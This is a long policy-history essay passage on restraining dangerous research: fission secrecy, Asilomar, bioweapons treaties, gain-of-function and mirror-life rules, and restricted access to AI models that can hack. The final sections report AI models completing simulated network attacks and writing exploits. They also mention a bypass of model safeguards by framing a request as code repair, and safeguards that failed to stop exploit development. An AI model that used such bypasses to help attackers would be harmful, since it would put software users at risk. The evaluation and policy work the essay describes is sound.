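The French estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government, and in Germany three physicists wrote to the authorities. Publication therefore helped start official research in both countries. Szilard's plan would have kept the British informed while leaving German physicists to make the estimate themselves, but it might not have worked for long, because Germany occupied Denmark in April 1940 and Paris in June, and copies of the manuscripts would have been in both places.

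American physicists agreed on secrecy in 1940 without government involvement. In May Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would also undergo fission. This was plutonium, which the United States used in the Nagasaki bomb. In June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of that process without noticing its connection to fission, and scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists. Within weeks the committee controlled what American journals printed about fission.

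Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because France was falling and people were more afraid. It also helped that he wrote to editors as chairman of a National Research Council subcommittee and promised that withheld papers would eventually be published with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. But the committee could not stop others from having the same ideas. In July 1940 the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested in a secret report that a reactor could make a new element usable in bombs.

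### Did secrecy mislead the German project?

A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. Graphite, a form of carbon, was far easier to obtain than heavy water, a rare form of water. In spring 1940 Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, and a senior colleague persuaded Fermi to keep the figure secret. In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured much higher absorption in German graphite. The Germans turned to heavy water, which they got from Norway until repeated attacks by Allied bombers and commandos disrupted the supply.

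Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *Piles of piles* (2020) likewise says that an error by Bothe led the Germans to drop graphite as a moderator. But *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) quotes the physicist Rudolf Peierls, who thought Bothe had measured correctly and his graphite contained impurities too slight for chemists to detect.

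In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data. Both sides had used the same wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons. The table gives the corrected figures. A millibarn is a unit for how readily nuclei absorb neutrons, and boron was the impurity that most increased the graphite's absorption.

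| Material | Absorption (millibarns) | Impurities, as parts per million of boron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | 0 |
| Purified American graphite, late 1942 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| American graphite from an unusually pure coke | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary American graphite | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| German graphite that Bothe tested | 7.7 | 6.6 |

A colleague of Bothe's had calculated that a reactor could not work if absorption was above 7.8 millibarns. Bothe's measurement of 9.2 was too high, but even the corrected value is only slightly below that limit.

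Fermi's secret figure was 3.0 millibarns, which Werner Heisenberg had already predicted in 1939. Publishing it would have given Bothe a reason to suspect his graphite rather than carbon itself. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron a few months later. In February 1942 the German army knew about the impurities but concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible. Germany was short of the coke used to make graphite and had received no American petroleum coke since January 1940. The Americans solved the problem with an exceptionally pure coke from Pennsylvania and the highest wartime priority for their orders.

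A Siemens manager claimed in 1947 that his company could have supplied some purer graphite in 1940. Park and colleagues suspect he meant graphite treated at higher temperatures, which would not have removed the boron. If they are right, secrecy prolonged the Germans' confusion by some months but was probably not why they failed to build a working reactor.

### How a Soviet physicist read the silence

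Soviet physicists had learned a great deal from foreign journals before the nuclear papers stopped. In February 1941, Maslov argued in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* that a chain reaction was possible, citing research mostly published abroad. Georgy Flyorov, a physicist serving in the Red Army, noticed in 1942 that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet project.

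The absence of nuclear papers was itself an information hazard, but it was only one of several clues. Soviet spies had passed on a British report about the bomb in autumn 1941, months before Flyorov wrote his letter. According to an archive's summary of a letter by Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, both scientists and intelligence reports led Stalin to start a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943. The spies' reports might have been enough without Flyorov's letter. Breit's committee could have made its censorship less obvious by approving more nuclear papers that were harmless, but scientists would still have had to find time to write them during the war.

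Espionage did far more damage to American secrecy than the absence of fission papers from the journals. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, independently gave Soviet agents information about the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American design. The stolen plans probably saved the Soviets a year or two. Their engineers still had to find uranium and build reactors, so the remaining secrecy about manufacturing methods and the expense of the work may have delayed them more than Breit's committee did.

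Once the United States had used the atomic bomb, everyone knew that one could work. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes how nine young physicists in Philadelphia set out in autumn 1945 to learn and publish how it worked, over the War Department's objections. Former Manhattan Project scientists exaggerated when they argued that there was "no secret to be kept", as the value of Fuchs's information shows, but they were right that physicists elsewhere could work out the basic principles.

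### The recombinant DNA pause

Biologists began a pause of their own in July 1974. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow this recombinant DNA in bacteria, and some feared that the bacteria might spread disease or cancer. Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment: those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and those that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They urged only caution about putting animal DNA into bacteria.

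In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under precautions matched to its risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not easily survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments would have to wait. The broad pause had lasted about seven months, although some scientists held back until the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued detailed rules in June 1976.

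Later evidence was reassuring. In 1977 specialists reviewed studies of the *E. coli* strain that most laboratories used and concluded that it was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Experiments reported in 1979 showed that virus DNA carried in these bacteria was much less infectious to mice than the virus itself. NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only modest precautions. Researchers had made human insulin in bacteria by 1978, and American patients could use it from 1982, so the pause can't have delayed the main medical benefits by much.

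Later evidence suggests that the research restricted at Asilomar posed little danger, although Asilomar is often cited as proof that early restraint prevents disaster. The pause was still a reasonable precaution because it was short and narrow, and because scientists could test the danger safely, one step at a time. The precautions were also graded, so officials could relax them for one kind of experiment without reopening the whole debate. By contrast, the group of pathogens under the strictest American security rules has only grown.

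The scientists were less successful at winning over the public. Many people resented researchers judging risks that fell on everyone. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while residents held their own review. The NIH rules have lasted half a century. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that covers all biological hazards but reduces paperwork for low-risk research.

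### A treaty without inspectors

The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda. A month after the meeting, the Biological Weapons Convention came into force, banning countries from developing, making or stockpiling such weapons. The Soviet Union had helped to negotiate the convention, but at about the same time its leaders were setting up Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines while secretly developing weapons. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom used the new genetic techniques that Western scientists were debating how to contain.

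The convention gave nobody the right to inspect a suspicious laboratory. A country could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union could veto any action there. Violations were also hard to detect from outside, because the convention allows research on vaccines and other protective measures, and a vaccine factory uses much of the same equipment as a weapons factory.

In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States suspected the truth but could not check. It learned much more about the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992, 17 years after the ban on biological weapons took effect.

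Without inspections, the United States also could not easily prove that it had complied. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but some Soviet officials believed, or said they believed, that it had continued in secret. A ban without inspections can therefore fail even with governments that would give up a weapon if they were sure their rivals had done so too. The convention did make these weapons illegitimate, which is why the Soviet Union had to hide its programme, and it left other countries free to develop defences.

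Inspectors can uncover a biological weapons programme if they have enough power. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. Those inspectors had exceptional authority over a defeated country and still needed four years. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would miss violations and expose both companies' secrets and biodefence work. The convention still has no routine inspections.

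### The fight over gain-of-function research

The dispute over gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, intensified in 2011, when two teams reported making H5N1 bird flu able to spread between mammals. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to such work so that governments could discuss it, and they later extended the halt to a year. Both original papers were published in full before the work resumed, so the halt delayed follow-up experiments but did not keep the methods secret. It also ended before its purpose was complete, as the US government did not release new rules until the following month, February 2013 (Yandell, *Regulating Dangerous Research*).

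In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS more harmful or contagious. Officials initially halted 21 projects but later let ten continue, including five on MERS. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so some scientists needed to adapt the virus to mice before they could test drugs and vaccines. The wording of the pause covered some of this defensive work as well as the experiments that worried people. The pause ended in December 2017, when officials began reviewing risky proposals individually.

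Supporters say these experiments show which changes in an animal virus would make it dangerous to people. Health agencies can then look for those changes in the viruses they collect and choose which vaccines to prepare. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, who wants the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps detect and treat disease.

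Critics reply that the same change can have different effects in different strains, and that surveillance is too patchy to catch most threats in time. Vaccine makers can also start from the strain that is spreading. According to Reason (2025), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya says that this research "does not protect us from pandemics" and that an accident could start one.

Bhattacharya's claim is too sweeping, because health agencies use known mutations when they assess new flu strains. But supporters have not shown that a particular gain-of-function experiment prevented an outbreak, and some of the same knowledge comes from studying natural strains or harmless virus fragments. Accidents are a real danger. The flu strain that spread worldwide in 1977 was nearly identical to strains from the 1950s and most likely came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Scientists still disagree about whether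 a laboratory accident caused COVID-19.

Fears about American-funded work in Wuhan, China, influenced the next set of rules. In May 2024 the White House announced a policy that would send more studies to special review, though University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that it was narrower than an earlier proposal. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the policy and suspended federally funded research that fitted a broad definition of dangerous gain-of-function work. In June NIH gave scientists 13 days to report any projects that might fit that definition, according to Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky 'gain of function' research 'effective immediately'*.

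New rules were due within a few months of the order but took almost 15 months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) sorts the affected research into four categories.

| Type of research | Federal funding |
| --- | --- |
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Banned |
| Potentially dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed if a review body finds that it does not belong in the banned category |
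| Research abroad involving countries, institutions or people "of concern" | Banned |
| Other risky research in countries with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after a risk assessment |

Research counts as dangerous if it has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or weakening a vaccine's effect, and could seriously harm society. A project that "could potentially" produce such an outcome goes to review, which should take no more than 90 days, or 30 in an emergency. A scientist or institution that violates these rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

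How strict the policy proves to be therefore depends largely on how officials tell a substantial risk from a potential one. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said that the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The policy does not prohibit the development of essential vaccines and treatments, but it is less clear about the basic research behind them. It also does not ban privately funded experiments or, in most cases, purely computational work. Stopping the private experiments would take a new law, and a wealthy laboratory could continue them in the meantime, much as Harvard did with stem cells.

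Agencies were due to issue detailed guidance by mid-November 2026, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that work identified as potentially dangerous will stay paused until the agency has its own requirements in place. The suspension was supposed to be brief but has already delayed this work by more than a year, and some of the work may turn out to be acceptable.

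The restrictions have also spread to research that does not alter viruses. In October 2026 NIH revived a network for studying emerging diseases but banned it from searching for new viruses in wildlife, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). Researchers objected that the ban conflicted with the network's mission. Collecting wild viruses carries some risk of infection, but banning it removes one way to find a threat before it reaches people.

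### Mirror life

The 2026 policy counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so the US government will not fund it. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and a mirror bacterium would use the forms that ordinary life mostly does not. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror microbe, and the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacterial populations might not be able to attack it.

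In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about mirror life in the journal *Science* and published a 299-page technical report. They could not rule out "pervasive lethal infections" in many plant and animal species, including humans, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*.

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria were in a better position than Szilard was in 1939, when Joliot's group already had a result, competitors and a plan for nuclear power. Mirror bacteria were still years away, and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists did not believe anyone was trying to make them.

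Some scientists think the danger is exaggerated. Ellington doubts that mirror bacteria would survive well, and many nutrients in nature have the wrong handedness for them. The scientists behind the warning reply that a lack of predators might let the bacteria spread anyway. Both arguments rest on theory and on experiments with individual molecules.

Restricting too much could also hold back medicine. According to Science Focus, mirror versions of proteins seem to last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune responses, which could make them useful drugs. Researchers can study such molecules without making a living cell, and the halt is aimed at mirror bacteria. But a tool such as a mirror ribosome, which would build mirror proteins, could make drugs cheaper and would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Banning it would protect people only if someone would otherwise go on to build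 the rest of the cell.

Policy experts differ over how quickly to move from promises to laws. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, which could lead to stronger government action. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, want the United States to begin work on legislation and treaties alongside voluntary measures, because laws and treaties take so long. They would treat defences against mirror organisms as a limited fallback. The parallel approach seems safer. Voluntary promises are working while nobody is close to creating mirror life, but one determined group could break them later. The Soviet programme also suggests that a treaty would need a way to check laboratories, and negotiators have failed for half a century to agree on one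 for ordinary biological weapons.

The American funding ban does not cover private money or other countries' laboratories. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing and that laboratories had already built several of its parts, including enzymes. Other biologists are trying to build an ordinary living cell from scratch, which the halt on mirror bacteria does not forbid. If they succeed, making a mirror cell will become much easier, and more people will be able to break the agreement.

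## Did limiting access to AI models that can hack give defenders a head start?

AI companies can build a dangerous capability and then limit who may use it. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote convincing English, but published only the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the largest version, which had 1.5 billion, for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released two intermediate versions in May and August while it looked for signs of misuse.

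Other people could copy the model in the meantime. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built his own version and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI staff and others. In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a version they had built with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. One group's decision to publish was enough to undermine the restraint of others, as it had been with Joliot's fission paper in 1939. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

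No wave of fake news followed the students' copy either, so GPT-2 was probably less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, and the delay can't have prevented much harm. Defenders also couldn't do much with the nine months. They could test detectors on the smaller versions, but they couldn't change people's tendency to believe what they read. A model that finds software flaws is more useful to defenders, because they can use it to fix the flaws before attackers have a similar model.

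### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. Mosk explains that Anthropic had not trained it specifically to hack, and that its skill came from better reasoning about code and from needing less human help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had nobody defending it.

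Under Project Glasswing, selected organisations could use the model to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source code. The 12 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million of free use of the model and pledged another $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

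The partners found flaws quickly, with more than 10,000 of high or critical severity by May 22, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its staff thought the newer model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

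Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws. The table tracks those that the model or a human reviewer rated high or critical.

| Serious flaws in open-source software, May 22, 2026 | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by a security firm or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
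| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

People had checked just over a quarter of the suspected flaws, and maintainers had patched 14 percent of those reported to them. Another 827 confirmed flaws had yet to be reported. For each flaw, someone has to reproduce it, judge its severity, look for an existing fix and write a report. A maintainer, often a volunteer, then has to design a patch. Maintainers were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

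The number of patches was low partly because the usual 90 days had not run out, and Anthropic may have missed patches that maintainers released without announcing them. Anthropic says a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that presumably leaves out flaws that had not yet been patched, in which case the true average is longer. Companies fixing their own code were faster. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. So for open-source software, maintainers' time was scarcer than access to a powerful model.

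A long list of unpatched flaws is also dangerous to keep. Anthropic, its partners and the security firms that check its findings now hold something like the stockpile that the Shadow Brokers stole from the NSA, and it could leak from any of them. They intend to report the flaws rather than exploit them, but a thief could exploit any that were still unpatched.

OpenAI released its comparable model, GPT-5.5, to the public on April 23 with restrictions on high-risk hacking tasks, and offered a less restricted version to security professionals it had vetted. Anthropic had a similar vetting programme for its public models, but gave only organisations it had chosen access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI's approach gives access to independent researchers, who find many of the flaws in other companies' software, but it depends more on the vetting and on the safeguards in the public version.

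### Did early access help?

Mosk compared 13 firms that had access to Mythos Preview (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none could join Glasswing. Mosk counted the flaws in each firm's products that were published from October 2025 to September 2026 and used the difference-in-differences method, as the studies of stem-cell funding did.

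The number of published flaws in Glasswing firms' products rose by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more per firm each month, from an average of 29. Flaws that could do more damage than the median flaw rose even faster, to about two and a half times the earlier level. The increase also included flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing checks on who may see a file, so the model was finding more than bugs that make a program crash.

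The two groups had not been diverging significantly before the launch, and Mosk found no effect when applying the same method as if the launch had happened a year earlier. The rise began in March, when many partners were already using the model. The flaws also seem to have been new discoveries, because the median time between reserving a catalogue number for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22. Releasing a backlog of old reports would have lengthened that time.

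Early access probably does not explain the whole increase. The firms' own security teams found about 32 flaws per firm each month after the launch, up from 4, but this accounts for only a third of the total rise, or two-fifths on a broader count. Reports from outside the firms roughly tripled, mostly because of people with no credited flaws in 2024. Some of them may have worked for other Glasswing partners, but independent researchers did not have Mythos Preview and may have been using other AI models.

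Chinese firms also could not use GPT-5.5 or the newer public Claude models, which most Glasswing firms could buy. So Mosk also compared Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China that were not in Glasswing at first. This comparison ends in May because some of those firms may have joined in June. Published flaws at Glasswing firms rose by about 40 percent relative to these firms, but this result is less certain. The figure is smaller partly because the period is shorter, since the rise relative to Chinese firms was also only 27 percent and 68 percent in the first two months. The larger rise after May could come from Mythos Preview, other American models or both.

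### More flaws published, no more exploited

Publishing a flaw can also inform attackers, but Mosk found no sign that twice as many publications led to many more attacks. Relative to Chinese firms, the share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 percent. The share that attackers were already exploiting on the day of publication fell by about 70 percent.

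These falls do not mean there were fewer attacks. Before the launch, the 13 firms together published about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them within three months, or 1.7 percent. If the firms published 760 flaws a month and attackers still exploited 6.5, the share would halve. This is roughly what happened. The number of exploited flaws did not change relative to the 26 large firms outside China, though the numbers are so small that Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

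The extra flaws scored as high as earlier ones on a standard measure of how likely a flaw is to be exploited, and other people published exploit code for them at about the usual rate. Yet attackers do not seem to have used them before publication or in the three months after. So Glasswing firms removed flaws that attackers had not found yet, but it is too early to say whether this prevented attacks. If it did, zero-day attacks should eventually become less frequent. But the firms suffer only about four a month, and attackers had probably prepared most of the April to September attacks before the launch.

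The study's design limits it in other ways. Anthropic chose the partners, which are among the world's largest software makers, while even the 27 best-known Chinese firms each published only about five flaws a month. The Chinese firms also follow different disclosure rules, although Mosk found no sign that the rules changed around the launch. Attacks on Chinese products come to light a median of 175 days after the flaw is published, compared with the day of publication for Glasswing firms. In the main comparison, attackers exploited only eight flaws in Chinese products within three months, too few for a firm estimate.

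Mosk also could not observe whether users installed the patches. Vendors and Linux distributors took no longer than before to release fixes for published flaws. But the firms published only roughly 470 extra flaws each month, far fewer than the 10,000 that partners found in the first weeks, so the delays may be concentrated among the unpublished flaws.

### How long did the head start last?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Sixteen days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent on AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6 percent. That difference is too small to show which model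 was better, but both scored well above OpenAI's previous model, which scored 52.4 percent.

Mythos Preview was still clearly better at writing exploits. The table also includes ExploitBench, which measures how many steps towards a working exploit a model can complete, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. AISI did not publish a comparable expert-task score for GLM-5.2.

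| Model | Who could use it | Expert tasks | 32-step attack | ExploitBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | Selected defenders | 68.6% | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards | 71.4% | Completed in 2 of 10 attempts | 40.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone | not given | Stalled around step 11 | 21.4% |

A newer version of Mythos Preview then became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks, AISI reported in May. So Anthropic had lost its lead on some tests within weeks but kept it on others. OpenAI's release also did not give attackers all the capabilities AISI measured in GPT-5.5, because the public version restricted dangerous uses.

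Open-weight models are a better measure of what attackers can get, since nobody can monitor or block the people who use them. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on separate hacking tasks, and Opus 4.5, which was seven months older, in simulated attacks. A long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with either Claude model.

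If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would have matched it between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that its results could not predict this, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances. Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, and its safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. AISI had published no further cyber tests of open-weight models by late October, so it is uncertain whether or when one caught up with Mythos Preview.

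How long a head start defenders need depends on how quickly they work. Suppose a partner found a flaw on April 7 and released a patch two weeks later. If its customers took 87 days to install the patch, the median that Moody's found for flaws already under attack, the typical customer would have been protected from the flaw by July 17. At that point the best open-weight model was still well behind Mythos Preview, so the head start was long enough for a flaw like this. It may not have been long enough for the thousands of suspected flaws that nobody had checked by late May.

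Each new model also restarts the race between attackers and defenders. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described how two OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulation. It has stronger security than the earlier network, and AISI did not deliberately plant a way in, so the models had to find their own. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test.

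Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of AI models that can hack changes the risks for every organisation. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, attackers could have a similar model without safeguards in the first half of 2027. Patching the flaws that Mythos Preview found will help against that model, but a stronger one will find others.

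### What attackers did in the same months

Software makers released patches at record rates over the summer, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks by late September, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). In October, the developers of the Linux kernel alone patched more than a thousand flaws. On November 3, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

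Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers using software that lets an AI model carry out an attack largely by itself. Security testers first built such software to find weaknesses in their clients' networks. Attackers combine it with cheap open models, or with access to other models bought from illegal resellers. Attackers reportedly used one of these tools, Artex, to break into the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it.

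The two November reports are compatible because these attackers mostly did not need newly discovered flaws. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses was new, and gave examples such as a forgotten key or an unprotected connection between programs. AI agents found them faster and more thoroughly than people would have, and at little cost. The agents were also easy to detect, though later tools may be stealthier.

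Glasswing could have done little about such attacks, because its partners patched flaws in widely used products, while these victims had set up their own systems insecurely. A head start would have helped them only if they had used it to fix those setups, which takes ordinary security work more than a powerful AI model. The NCSC thought that standard practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

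### Companies and countries without access

Anthropic's terms excluded companies controlled from China and Russia, such as Huawei, Lenovo and Kaspersky. Mosk compares this to an export control and argues that if companies keep releasing models this way, a country's security will depend partly on its access to foreign AI. Among Chinese products, attackers mostly exploit flaws in routers and cameras, which they link into large networks of infected devices. Customers in many countries own these products, so some of the harm also falls on people outside China and Russia.

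Including Chinese companies would also have been risky, because under China's two-day reporting rule, flaws found by Mythos Preview could have reached the state's hackers before anyone had patched them. That risk does not justify excluding small companies in friendly countries. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need the most advanced security tools, but only about 200 organisations had access to the model after the June expansion.

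Some of the benefit spread to companies without access, because Glasswing changed where outside researchers looked. Many of them earn rewards for each flaw they report, and they now had to compete with the partners' own AI-assisted teams. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers who had found at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there than expected, based on the reports of researchers who had not worked on that code before. They reported about two and a half times as many flaws as expected in the code of other firms outside China, and were no more likely to stop working.

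The numbers behind these percentages are small. For the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing firms' code, the fall amounts to about one flaw every two years, and some of it may be the continuation of an earlier decline. These researchers also found more flaws in Chinese products, but that estimate is based on very few people. Fixes to open-source software probably spread the benefit further, since anyone can install them, including the companies that Anthropic excludes.

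### The tools around a weaker model

Limiting access to one model may achieve little if attackers can do similar work with a weaker model and better software around it. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) combined a model small enough to run on a consumer computer (1.2 billion parameters) with hand-written tools for spotting and confirming flaws. The system found all nine flaws they had planted in a test program. Without the tools, the model could not confirm any of them with a crash, and it pointed to the right line of code for only two.

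Nearly all the skill therefore came from the people who wrote the tools, and finding planted flaws is much easier than finding unknown ones. But Riegler and colleagues also cite a project that automatically improved the software around a larger open-weight model. The resulting system found ten unknown flaws in a widely used browser, two of them critical, using 192 specialised processors for a week. A well-funded attacker could do the same without Mythos Preview. An unskilled attacker couldn't build either system but might be able to run a published one. The NCSC blames the recent attacks partly on how widely available such tools are.

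Riegler and colleagues conclude that restricting a model is necessary but not sufficient. They want whoever assembles the system around a model to be responsible for assessing what it can do. Their main example is an American order of June 2026 that suspended foreigners' access to two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers to comply. As the company understood it, the government acted because someone had bypassed the safeguards, essentially by asking a model to read code and fix its flaws.

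Anthropic replied that the flaws were simple and that other public models could find them without any trick. The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to measure how much an attacker would gain, so they could not settle the matter quickly. The government lifted the order on June 30, after its own researchers tested the safeguards and found them very strong. For about three weeks, defenders who had used the two models could not use them, while attackers could still use open-weight models.

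### Does restriction hurt defenders most?

The security researcher Joshua Saxe objects to policies like the June order. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that defenders have more to gain from AI than attackers do, because there are more defenders, they have more computing power, and they can check software before they release it. He argues that a better model would help skilled attackers little, since a team of them can already break into almost any organisation. He also thinks attackers tend to avoid closed models because the companies that run them watch for misuse.

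Saxe proposes making the strongest closed models widely available, with monitoring, and having American companies release stronger open-weight models too. He accepts that this would help some attackers, but he thinks it would be worse for democratic countries to run much of their computing on Chinese models, which might one day act against them.

Defenders benefit from these advantages only if they can use them quickly, and the backlog of open-source patches suggests that many can't. Dave Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders at first, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Attackers can let an AI agent fail many times, which a hospital can't do with the systems that keep its patients alive. Saxe is only partly right about closed models, since the illegal resellers that the NCSC mentions would have few customers if attackers used only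 free models.

His argument about skilled teams leaves out attackers who could not write an exploit themselves. In Commey's model, they gain the most from an open release, about twice as much as defenders, so restriction can be worthwhile even if it hardly slows a state. The NCSC's account fits this. It said the tools in the recent attacks gave attackers no ability beyond a typical attacker's existing reach, so ordinary criminals do not yet seem to be finding and exploiting unknown flaws as Mythos Preview can. But they may not need to while so many organisations leave old weaknesses open.

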